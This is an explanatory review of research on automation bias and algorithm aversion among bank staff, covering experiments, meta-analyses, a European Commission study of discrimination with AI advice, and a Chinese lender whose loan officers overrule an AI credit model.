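# Automation bias and distrust of AI among bank staff, and how to design human oversight of automated decisions

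## Following wrong AI advice and rejecting right advice

Banks began to computerize credit assessment in the 1950s, and software now plays a part in many staff decisions. Before deciding, an employee sees an AI recommendation, which may be a risk score, a suggestion to approve or reject, or a drafted document. The employee can then err by following a wrong recommendation or by overriding a right one. Psychologists call the first automation bias and the second algorithm aversion, and have mostly studied them separately, on different tasks. In a bank, both occur in the same office, and sometimes in the same person. Reducing one can also worsen the other. For example, staff whose manager has told them to be more sceptical will probably reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

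### Where bank staff meet AI, and who decides

In lending, a model turns hard information (facts a bank can record as data, such as income, debts and repayment history) into a credit score. This score often decides the outcome for ordinary consumer loans. *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion* (Gsenger and Strle, 2021) reviews research on attitudes to automated decisions and applies it to credit scoring, where it describes systems that barely permit human intervention. Loan officers tend to have more discretion with small firms and with applications close to the cut-off. An officer or a credit committee usually makes the final decision in these cases, partly because of soft information (knowledge that is hard to record as data, such as a borrower's explanation of an odd cash flow).

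In fraud and money-laundering teams, software flags unusual transactions, and an analyst closes each alert or escalates it. Escalated money-laundering alerts typically go to a compliance officer, who decides whether to report the customer to the authorities. Staff therefore make the final decision on flagged transactions but have very little say over those the software lets through. Many flagged transactions are legitimate, and analysts who see enough of these false alarms may stop reading alerts closely.

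Card payments happen too fast for a person to review, so software blocks or releases them, and staff get involved afterwards, when the customer calls. For large transfers, banks commonly require a second employee to confirm the order before the money leaves. That employee is a human in the loop, meaning someone who must review or approve an automated output before it takes effect. When a language model drafts a document, such as a credit memo or a reply to a complaint, the person who signs it makes the final decision. How effective this check is depends on whether the signer reads the draft.

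### One loan, several kinds of mistake

Suppose a bakery applies for a 50,000-euro loan and the AI recommendation is to approve it. The file also contains a letter from the tax office about a large unpaid debt, which is not in the model's data, so the recommendation is wrong. A loan officer who approves the loan anyway shows *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, even when available evidence shows it to be wrong. She may not have opened the letter, or she may have read it and explained it away, or looked at it without taking in its contents.

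Suppose she has not opened an attachment in her last two hundred files, because the recommendations kept turning out fine. This is *complacency*, which means checking a system less because it has usually been right. It is a habit that can be present even when the recommendation is correct, whereas automation bias appears only when the advice is bad.

Without the tax letter, the recommendation to approve the bakery's loan would be right. Suppose the officer still rejects the loan because the same model recommended a café that defaulted in the spring. This is *algorithm aversion*, or distrust, the tendency to discount or reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

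An *override* is any staff decision, good or bad, that departs from the AI recommendation. The officer who reads the tax letter and turns the bakery down has overridden the model, but she isn't showing aversion. Approving a sound bakery on correct advice isn't bias either, however often she does it. *Appropriate reliance* means following the recommendation when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A bank therefore learns little from its override rate alone, because a branch whose staff agree with 98% of recommendations may be accepting them without checking, or may have a very good model.

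Researchers sometimes conflate a lack of checking with automation bias. Gsenger and Strle cite a study by Schäufele in which operators of credit-scoring systems saw no reason to question the scores, although they could have filed a complaint. Gsenger and Strle see this as a sign of automation bias, but it is more directly evidence of a lack of checking. Establishing automation bias would also require evidence that some of the scores were wrong and that the operators had the means to notice.

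### The founding experiments

Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation research. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment with 80 students at a simplified flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do, but it failed to announce 6 events and gave a wrong instruction for another 6. The experimenters had told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate.

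Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it didn't announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka calls these *omission errors*, where people fail to notice a problem because the automation didn't detect it. In a bank, an employee might have an account open and still overlook a fraudulent transfer because no alert appeared. *Commission errors*, where people act on a wrong directive without verifying it or despite contrary evidence, were more common. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

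In the same experiment, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed it when the gauges contradicted it, so a poster reminding staff that the model makes mistakes seems unlikely to do much. The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without it, because the aid prevented more errors than it caused.

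Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the accumulated experiments and explained both tendencies in terms of attention. Complacency appears when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. As Gsenger and Strle summarize the review, complacency is worst with highly reliable systems, and people detect more failures when a system is visibly imperfect. Automation bias also arises because people use simple rules to save mental effort, credit the machine with greater analytic power than their own, and hand over responsibility to it as they might to a colleague. The review also found less bias with systems that help a person analyse information than with systems that recommend a specific action. In a bank, a loan officer with a full queue and a dependable model would therefore be the most likely to miss the tax letter,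 and there is little reason to blame her character.

The classic work on distrust, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), reports five studies in which people predicted outcomes such as MBA students' performance, using the students' application data. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately. The human forecasts had 15–29% more error in the MBA task and 90–97% more in a task about airline passengers. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had watched it outperform the human. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it in every study that varied what people saw, while seeing the human's larger mistakes mostly did not change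 confidence in the human.

### What later work changed

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) showed that the aversion gives way rather easily. In one experiment, 288 people forecast school students' test results, again for money. When they had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% used them. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, 76% used them, and they moved the forecasts by less than 5 points on average. When they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% used the model. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made no difference to people's willingness to use the model. People may have objected largely to being unable to step in.

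Aversion may not be the normal response to AI. Gsenger and Strle point to experiments by Logg and colleagues in which people preferred algorithmic advice to human advice, at least before they had seen it fail. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sets of findings with a meta-analysis that pools more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, co-author Jackson Lu says people appreciate AI when they think both that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task needs no personal treatment; otherwise they are averse to it. Among consumers, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) put the average aversion at only about a fifth of a standard deviation and describe it as dependent on context and changing fast. Lu's rule suggests that bank staff would readily accept a card-fraud score but resist a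 score for a family firm they have known for years. But these studies mostly measure preferences, and a loan officer's preference can differ from what she does late in the week with many files to get through.

Field evidence on how experienced staff respond to wrong scores is rare, and an important early case comes from outside banking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether a report of possible mistreatment needs an investigation. A technical glitch made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so some of the displayed scores were wrong, usually by a little. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike Skitka's students, they did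 this work for a living. They also had information from the phone call that the model lacked, which makes the hotline a closer parallel to a loan officer with soft information than a flight simulator is.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also explain why the two literatures overlapped so little. Research on automation bias mostly used diagnostic tasks, where the correct answer can be found by checking, while research on aversion mostly used prognostic tasks, where the outcome lies in the future and any forecaster, human or machine, will sometimes be wrong. On that reasoning, staff should be prone to automation bias when they check a drafted memo and to distrust when they make lending decisions. This is only a rough guide, because the same file can raise both kinds of question. The bakery's file raises the diagnostic question of whether there is a tax debt and the prognostic question of whether the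 owner will repay.

### When overrides help

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) formally defines human oversight as a rule that takes the case, the machine's output and the person's own expertise, and returns either accept or reject. When the decision is yes or no, rejecting the machine's answer means choosing the opposite one, so every override either corrects an error or creates one.

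Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *w* the share of its wrong advice that staff override, and *r* the share of its right advice that they override. Out of all decisions, staff repair a fraction (1−*p*)*w* and spoil a fraction *p*·*r*. The accuracy of the two together is

*p* + (1−*p*)*w* − *p*·*r*,

and staff add accuracy only if (1−*p*)*w* is greater than *p*·*r*.

Staff can override wrong advice much more often than right advice and still make decisions less accurate. For example, a model might give right advice on 900 of 1,000 loan applications and wrong advice on the other 100. If staff override 40% of the wrong advice and 6% of the right advice, they are almost seven times as likely to override a bad recommendation as a good one. But they correct 40 errors and create 54, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.6%. If they override only 4% of the right advice, they create 36 errors, and accuracy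 rises to 90.4%. The break-even point is about 4.4%.

Because right recommendations far outnumber wrong ones, overrides raise accuracy only if staff are much more likely to override a wrong recommendation than a right one. At 90% accuracy they must be more than nine times as likely, and at 98% more than 49 times. At 98%, staff who catch 40% of the errors must wrongly override less than about 0.8% of the right recommendations. Better models therefore make useful overriding harder, and staff also have difficulty staying alert for rare errors. Put more simply, overrides raise accuracy if more than half of them are correct. In the first version of the example, 40 of 94 overrides were correct, and in the second, 40 of 76 were.

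Accuracy counts every error equally, but some errors cost a bank more than others. A borrower who defaults can cost the lender much of the loan, while turning away a good customer costs it the profit on one. The condition then becomes (1−*p*)*w* × (average cost of the errors that staff repair) > *p*·*r* × (average cost of the errors they create), so it matters whether staff change approvals to rejections or rejections to approvals. For illustration, the cost of a default is set at five times that of a lost good customer. The table shows the two extreme cases, where all overrides go one way, with costs in units of one lost good customer.

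| Staff turn… | Right advice overridden | Accuracy | Errors repaired | Errors created | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approvals into rejections | 6% | 88.6% | 40 defaults avoided (+200) | 54 good customers lost (−54) | +146 |
| approvals into rejections | 4% | 90.4% | 40 defaults avoided (+200) | 36 good customers lost (−36) | +164 |
| rejections into approvals | 6% | 88.6% | 40 good customers won (+40) | 54 defaults (−270) | −230 |
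| rejections into approvals | 4% | 90.4% | 40 good customers won (+40) | 36 defaults (−180) | −140 |

In the first row, staff make decisions less accurate but increase the bank's profit, while in the last row they make decisions more accurate but lose the bank money. If a default loses the bank five times what a repaid loan earns, rejecting applicants the model would approve pays only if more than one in six of them would have defaulted. Approving applicants the model would reject pays only if more than five in six of them would repay. From the lender's financial standpoint, staff therefore need much stronger evidence to override a rejection than to override an approval. This calculation leaves out the applicant's interest, and a bank that relied on it alone would turn away many creditworthy borrowers.

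A bank can see whether its borrowers repay, but it does not normally find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so it can't calculate *w* and *r* from its records alone.

### What each error does to a bank

When staff follow every AI recommendation, the bank loses the human check it believes it has. If a glitch like Allegheny County's hit a lender whose officers approved whatever the score supported, the wrong scores would determine who got loans. The bank would take credit losses on applicants scored too favourably and discriminate against any group scored too harshly. Management might not notice the fault for a long time, because there would be no overrides in the records to draw attention to it.

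The harm from unwarranted overrides is harder to notice. Two officers reach different decisions on the same file, so the applicant's chances depend on who handles it. The bank loses good customers to competitors. It also pays for data, a model and its validation, but ends up with decisions close to those it made before. Overrides can also introduce discrimination. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on American courts that use risk scores before trial, where judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. An average override rate does not show such differences between groups.

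### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined whether people in experiments meet the break-even condition. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and measured effects in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations (0.2 is small and 0.5 medium). Humans with AI did clearly better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

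The average matters less than how the results differed depending on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%, so the participants' bad overrides outnumbered their good ones by 4 in every 100 reviews. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the two together 90%. The researchers hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong, which fits these numbers.

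The right comparison for a bank depends on whether it could leave the person out of the decision. If law or policy requires a human decision, doing better than the unaided human is a real gain. If the bank is free to automate, the relevant figure is −0.23, or perhaps −0.54 in lending, where a good model may well predict better than the officer.

The newest synthesis finds the same pattern for newer technology. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search the literature, pick the studies and extract the numbers, which yielded 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results included a measure of the AI alone, so the second figure is based on far less data, and the researchers' own checks of the agents' work were small.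 The analysis also left out experiments with simple predictive models, a category that includes many credit scores. For banks, it is therefore relevant to drafted documents and chat assistants, while the 2024 analysis remains the closer match for credit scores.

The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, showing people an explanation of the AI's output made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over the unaided human, as was having the person and the machine handle different parts of the task. Both patterns are correlations across very varied experiments.

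In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think the 2024 result is too pessimistic because of how the experiments were designed. They re-examined its 74 papers and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and that only 10 of the 74 told participants which answers had been correct. When people got explanations but not outcomes, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When they got both, the combination tended to do better (*g* = 0.3), but the uncertainty interval for that estimate includes zero and none of the studies had deliberately varied feedback.

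It may also matter whether people interact with the AI or only receive its advice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports gains of 16 to 24 percentage points for people who worked with an AI interactively, including gains on problems the AI could not solve alone. In a second dataset, where people only received the AI's advice, the teams gained nothing on the cases the AI got wrong.

A credit score on a loan officer's screen is that kind of one-way advice, and the feedback that Berger and colleagues want is hard to get in lending. They note that late or noisy feedback obstructs learning. A loan can take years to go bad, and by then the officer may have changed branches. Fraud analysts get feedback faster, because customers usually complain soon after they find a payment they did not make.

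## The European Commission's experiment with bank and personnel staff

Most of the experiments described so far used students or online volunteers. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, recruited bank and personnel staff to test whether human review of AI recommendations prevents discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the choices of 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 705 of them in banking. The lending and hiring decisions were simulated, with small amounts of real money at stake.

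### A loan that nobody had to repay

The researchers needed applicants whose behaviour they already knew. In February 2023 they had 528 members of the public in the two countries play a trust game, a standard experiment in economics. Each player decided how many points to return, from 0 to 300, if a banker lent them 100 and an investment turned these into 300. They returned 108 points on average, and the median was 100, the same amount the banker had lent. The same people also spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for job performance.

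That summer, each member of the bank staff saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to. The researchers then paid each staff member whatever one of their chosen applicants had handed back, at 4.3 euros per 100 points. Forty-eight of the bank staff got nothing beyond their fee for taking part, because the applicant who determined their payment had kept everything. Personnel staff chose between job applicants in the same way and earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums.

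The screen showed six facts about each applicant: gender, age band, nationality, education, income and an interview score. The "interview" was a short questionnaire about how the applicant had found the adding task, even in the lending version. About a third of the deciders saw only these facts. The others also saw the AI's grades, from two minuses to two pluses, for individual characteristics and for the applicant overall. The AI recommended the applicant with the better overall grade.

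The experiment used a "fair" AI, which made its predictions without gender or nationality, and a "generic" AI, which used both and graded men well above women and Germans slightly above Italians. The researchers told deciders which kind they had. They warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and told everyone that they were free to ignore the grades. Beforehand, the deciders had stated which characteristics mattered to them and what type of applicant they preferred.

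### How little the advice changed

Without AI, participants did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, and having an AI did not improve their results. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank staff: points repaid by the applicants they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Bank staff: points repaid if they had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
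| Personnel staff: sums solved by the applicants they chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Personnel staff: sums solved if they had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, deciders chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The rate would be the same if one decider in ten followed every recommendation and the other nine chose at random.

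Staff followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, although Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted before collecting the data that they would. Afterwards, they also rated the two as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them plainly how each one worked. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, so a bank may learn very little from asking its staff how much they rely on a model.

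The generic AI nevertheless affected who was chosen. Without AI, bank and personnel staff together slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. Bank staff alone showed no clear preference by gender or nationality. The advantage for women disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI shifted choices towards men and towards Germans.

The two accounts of the experiment agree on a shift towards men but differ on its size. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. One passage in the longer 2025 account describes only a smaller disadvantage for men, with a reversal among male deciders.

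### Both errors in the same set of choices

Staff could mostly ignore an AI and still pick up its bias. When people ignore the grades and choose more or less at random, their choices go in both directions and cancel out over thousands of pairs. The generic AI always favoured men and Germans, so even a weak influence on each choice changed the totals.

Whether a decision was an error depends on whether the standard is repayment or fairness. The generic AI gave the best advice on repayment in the lending experiment, so by that standard the deciders were wrong to override it so often. By the standard of fairness, they were wrong to let it influence them on gender and nationality after an explicit warning. The same person could make both mistakes within 12 pairs, by turning down a recommended applicant who would have repaid well and then choosing a German over an Italian because of the nationality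 grade.

Relying on the generic AI appropriately would have meant using its grades for income or education and disregarding those for gender and nationality. The screen listed the grades separately, so participants could in principle have done this. But the nationality grades made them more likely to choose Germans, while the separate effect of the gender grades was marginal.

### Was it distrust?

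In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The Commission's own summaries differ in emphasis. The EU Policy Lab, the unit behind the study, wrote in *Fair decision-making* (2024) that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Ten months later, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), it wrote that they were "just as likely to follow advice" from either kind of AI. Both statements are true, but someone who read only the second could easily think that overseers usually followed the AI's advice.

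Staff rejected advice that was better than their own judgment, but it is much less certain that they did so because the advice came from an algorithm. No group received the same recommendations from a human colleague, and people might have ignored those too. The stakes were also tiny, as the average bank decider gave up only 10 points, or 43 cents, by overriding the generic AI. Some of the 55% may reflect people clicking through a survey, although the choices weren't entirely random, since deciders favoured applicants with higher incomes and better interview scores.

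There were also good reasons to doubt the AI. The researchers trained each model to separate the best 30% of applicants from the rest, and report that the generic lending model was right 91.7% of the time and the fair one 84.5%. Answering "no" for every applicant would have been right about 70% of the time. They obtained these figures by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the applicants, checking on the remaining fifth, and repeating this for each fifth. They kept no separate test set, and acknowledge that the models may do worse on new people. The staff were also choosing among the same 528 people whose data had trained the models. Following the AI would have paid better in this experiment, because the applicants it recommended had repaid more. But a bank shouldn't expect the same advantage with new customers, and it was reasonable for a loan officer to doubt that age, education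 and income could predict a stranger's generosity.

### Following the advice that suits you

Gaudeul and colleagues also argue that staff accepted recommendations that matched their own biases and rejected those that did not, a pattern researchers call *selective adherence*. They cite an earlier study in which police officers were more inclined to follow an AI recommendation when it matched their professional intuition. Selective adherence could lead the same person to make both errors. For example, a loan officer who distrusts young applicants might accept every rejection of a young applicant without checking and override every approval.

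The evidence for selective adherence in this experiment is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Staff certainly acted on their preferences, and those who said they preferred Italians chose more Italians. But someone who prefers Germans will often agree with an AI that grades Germans higher, even if she never looks at the grades. To show selective adherence, the researchers would need to find that the AI influenced people more when it favoured the candidates they already preferred. Deciders who already preferred men would then choose more men under the generic AI, while those who preferred women would not change their choices, and the gap between the two groups would widen.

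Most results did not fit selective adherence. Deciders' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as with none, so the generic AI seems to have moved people by similar amounts whatever they preferred. The one result that does fit is that the generic AI shifted male deciders towards men more than it shifted female deciders. Gaudeul and colleagues contradict themselves on nationality, writing in one place that the AI had more effect on Italian deciders and in another that it had more effect on Germans.

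The same comparison tested a theory by the economist T. A. Khan that even a fair AI can make discrimination worse. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and a biased employer hires the man unless the woman is better by at least 2. With a perfectly accurate AI, the employer sees a gap of 1 and hires the man. Without it, the employer might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The experiment showed no such effect, but it was a weak test because the effect depends on people using the AI to judge quality, and these participants barely used it.

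### What the staff said afterwards

Thirteen volunteers from the experiment gave hour-long interviews, and seven of them, all Italian, later joined group workshops. One table in the 2025 account lists four of the thirteen as bankers, while another lists nine. The volunteers generally liked AI for processing data, were warier of using it to make decisions, and doubted that it could judge an interview.

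Interviewees tended to put company policy ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. One German interviewee from finance said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Others said they would follow their employer's instructions on which applicants to favour and did not see challenging those instructions as their role. Gaudeul and colleagues infer that overseers go along with a discriminatory AI when it serves the organization's aims. This is plausible, but the experiment involved no employer, and deciders who cared mainly about returns should have followed the generic AI more than the fair one.

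The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. One described a practice that let staff override a recommendation if they had a good reason, such as having spoken to the customer. Finance staff in the workshop wanted to see how past recommendations had turned out, and said that good results would make them rely on the AI more. They had no such record in the experiment.

### From the trust game to a loan desk

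A trust game measures generosity towards a stranger more than ability to repay. No applicant lost a job between borrowing and repaying, and no contract required anyone to repay. The deciders also had no soft information. The generic AI had all six facts that they knew about each applicant, so their overrides could reflect only a different reading of those facts. A loan officer who has met the borrower has more information, and her overrides may well be better than those in the experiment.

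The participants came from online panels of professionals. Of the 1,512 panel members who started the banking version, 558 failed the comprehension checks and another 190 gave up. More than nine in ten of the final banking sample said that other employees reported to them, so either most were managers or some overstated their position. During the experiment, they had no supervisor, queue of files or waiting customer, all of which might make staff at work follow a recommendation more readily.

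### Does human review prevent discrimination?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly to protect fundamental rights. In this experiment, human review probably weakened the generic AI's bias but did not keep it out of the decisions. If the AI had decided alone, its strong preference for men would have carried over fully into the outcomes. The deciders mostly ignored its recommendations, so they passed on only part of that preference. But by ignoring the AI they also lost most of its useful advice, and nothing suggests that they selectively rejected the discriminatory recommendations.

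German deciders remained biased against Italians even when they used the fair AI, which took no account of nationality. The researchers had removed the applicant's nationality from the model's data but not from the staff's screens, and they did not test removing it from both.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors privacy in EU institutions, similarly warns that adding a human reviewer is unlikely in itself to prevent harmful outcomes, often because organizations implement the review badly or the reviewer lacks control over the system (EDPS, 2025). Lack of control can't explain the results in the Commission's experiment, since the people making the decisions could ignore the AI whenever they liked.

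Leaving difficult cases entirely to people is also risky. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines consumer-credit systems that withhold the AI recommendation when the model is uncertain, so that staff decide alone. Predictions would tend to be less certain for applicants from groups with thin credit histories, so these applicants would wait longer and depend more on the judgment, and possibly the prejudice, of an individual loan officer. The paper makes a legal argument about a hypothetical lender and does not measure this effect. In the Commission's experiment, bank staff who worked without AI showed no clear gender or nationality bias, but they chose no better than chance.

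Sargeant and colleagues would rather show staff every recommendation and put a yellow flag on the uncertain ones, though they are unsure whether this would improve decisions. A flag on a single case may work better than a general warning at the start, which had little visible effect in the Commission's experiment. Participants who knew their AI took gender and nationality into account followed it as often as others followed the fair AI.

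## A Chinese lender whose loan officers can overrule the AI

The bank staff in the Commission's experiment had no information about applicants that the AI lacked. Loan officers at a lender to small business owners in Zhejiang, in eastern China, make real loans, and they talk to each applicant for about half an hour before accepting or overruling the AI's recommendation. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the company's records to estimate when the officers' changes make or lose money. The company is a licensed lender rather than a bank, and the credit limits it approved in 2024 averaged 162,000 yuan, or about $22,000.

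### Why the lender brought people back

From 2016 to 2020, the company's loan officers assessed every application themselves. In 2021 the company handed all decisions to an AI, and for about two and a half years nobody reviewed them. In mid-2023 it hired experienced loan officers from other financial institutions and gave them the final decision, with the AI in an advisory role.

Chen and colleagues attribute the change to a cap on interest rates and to competition, not to poor performance by the AI. Regulators had capped the company's rates at 24%, so the model could no longer make up for a risky borrower by charging more. A lender in that position has to turn more people away or find out more about them. Competition was also pushing the company towards a wider range of small businesses, for which soft information presumably matters more.

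### One application, from app to decision

Suppose a restaurant owner applies through the company's app. A customer officer, whose job is to bring in applications, helps her complete the form and collects the restaurant's accounts. The AI combines these with more than 20,000 variables from the central bank's credit registry, commercial data vendors and records of her spending. It estimates the risk and looks for the terms that would earn the lender the most under the interest cap. Its report recommends approval or rejection and, in either case, gives an amount, an interest rate and a repayment period.

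The system then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who holds an online meeting with the restaurant owner and the customer officer. Afterwards the loan officer approves or rejects the loan, sets the terms, and files a report that gives the reasons and records what came up in the meeting. Approved borrowers get a line of credit, which they draw on four times on average.

The officers often overruled the AI. It had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans they approved in 2024. On average, they set credit limits 27% higher than it recommended, terms eight months longer, and interest rates 3.6 percentage points lower. They rarely refused a loan that the AI recommended approving. They mostly used their power to lend more, whereas human oversight is usually meant to stop bad decisions.

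### Putting a price on an override

Chen and colleagues measured an officer's contribution to a loan as

100 × (actual profit − estimated profit on the AI's terms) / amount lent.

Profit here means the present value of everything the borrower paid, minus the amount lent. In one of the researchers' examples, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 and repaid it within the year, for a profit of 5,933 yuan. They assume that a borrower with half the limit would have drawn half as much, so on the AI's terms the company would have lent 50,000 yuan and made 3,491. The officer's contribution is the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount lent.

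The officer in this example charged less interest than the AI recommended, so the whole gain comes from the assumption about how much the borrower would have drawn under the AI's terms. If the borrower would have drawn 100,000 yuan anyway, which the AI's limit allowed, the AI's terms would have earned about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's contribution would be a loss of about 1%. Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that drawings rise almost one for one with the limit. But officers may give higher limits to people who say they need more money, which could also explain that pattern.

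On this measure, the officers added value on average. Loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms. Relative to the amount lent, the average contribution was only 0.2%, with a standard deviation of 6.2%. On 43% of loans, the officers' changes lost money. Differences between the loan limits set by the officers and the AI mattered most, accounting for over a third of the variation in contributions. Approving a loan that the AI had rejected made no difference once the researchers controlled for the loan's terms.

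The company also rarely loses the money it lends, because its debt collectors are unusually forceful. They may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying, and China has no personal bankruptcy. Approving a bad borrower therefore costs the company less than it would cost most European banks.

### What made overrides better or worse

The table shows how the officers' contribution differed between loans with and without each feature, after adjusting for the month, the borrower's industry and the individual officer.

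| Factor | How Chen and colleagues measured it | Share of loans | Change in contribution (yuan per 100,000 lent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft information | Officer's comments among the longest quarter | 25.3% | +366 |
| Soft information | Comments discuss the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +215 |
| Soft information | Comments mention family support | 12.7% | +460 |
| Soft information | Comments explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
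| Soft information | An existing client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | 34.3% | +219 |
| Personal ties | Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −998 |
| Weak monitoring | Customer officer works in a remote province | 12.6% | −596 |
| Sales pressure | Officer is behind on approvals for the time of day | 41.1% | −700 |
| Algorithm aversion | Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1,465 |
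| Algorithm aversion | Officer requested documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −481 |
| Fatigue | Approval between 10 and 11 am or 4 and 5 pm | 25.6% | −233 |
| Fatigue | Approval just before or after a public holiday, or on a make-up working day | 5.0% | −385 |

To find the soft information, three research assistants labelled the topics in 2,000 of the officers' comments, and the researchers trained a language model on those labels to sort the rest. One officer explained that a borrower's debts had grown because of work on the family home, which was now finished. This is a very good reason to override a lending model, because the model has data on the rise in debt but not on its cause.

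An earlier study of a different Chinese lender supports this division of labour. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, examined more than 30,000 small-business loans made when the lender had no algorithm for rating borrowers. Officers based their decisions on 25 to 56 recorded variables, while a machine-learning model found 147 that helped predict repayment. Giving the larger loans to the borrowers the model favoured would have raised profit by at least 38%. But the part of the officers' decisions that the recorded data could not explain, which Liu treats as soft information, also strongly predicted loan outcomes. Officers overreacted to alarming figures by making loans too small, but they also responded by finding out more. An officer with a good model should probably let it weigh the figures and use the meeting with the borrower to ask about unusual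 ones.

The Zhejiang lender deliberately put loan officers under sales pressure by showing each officer's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room. Chen and colleagues counted officers as under pressure when their approvals so far that day were below the median for all officers over the same hours in the previous week. Officers who were behind made worse changes to the AI's terms, presumably because an extra approval helped them catch up. In the remote provinces, the problem is supervision. Loan officers are supposed to visit customer officers to check that they do not misrepresent applicants, but they may visit less often when the trip is long.

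The twelve features and the adjustments together account for only 3% of the variation in the officers' contributions. The features help describe averages over thousands of loans, but they are of very little use in judging whether a particular override was wise.

### Profits that nobody earned

The lender never issued these loans on the AI's terms, so every comparison relies on a hypothetical outcome. In a conference discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu is most troubled by the assumption that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the AI's terms. If an officer doubles a loan and the borrower can't keep up the payments, the researchers assume that the smaller loan would have failed too. This hides the damage in the cases where an override does the most harm.

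The assumption is even stranger for loans that the AI wanted to reject. Chen and colleagues suppose that the company would have lent that money to other people at the previous month's average interest rate, but they still base the repayments on the rejected borrower's. Their comparison therefore leaves out the benefit of spotting bad borrowers, which is much of what a credit model is for. About one loan in six was in default, which the company defines as a payment more than ten days late. Most of the findings hold when the researchers exclude those loans, but doing so also removes the overrides that ended in default.

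The estimate could also understate how much the officers added. If the company couldn't have found other borrowers, the AI alone would have earned nothing on the applications it rejected. An average gain of 0.2% is so small that a modest error in either direction could change the result, so the study doesn't establish whether the officers did better than the AI.

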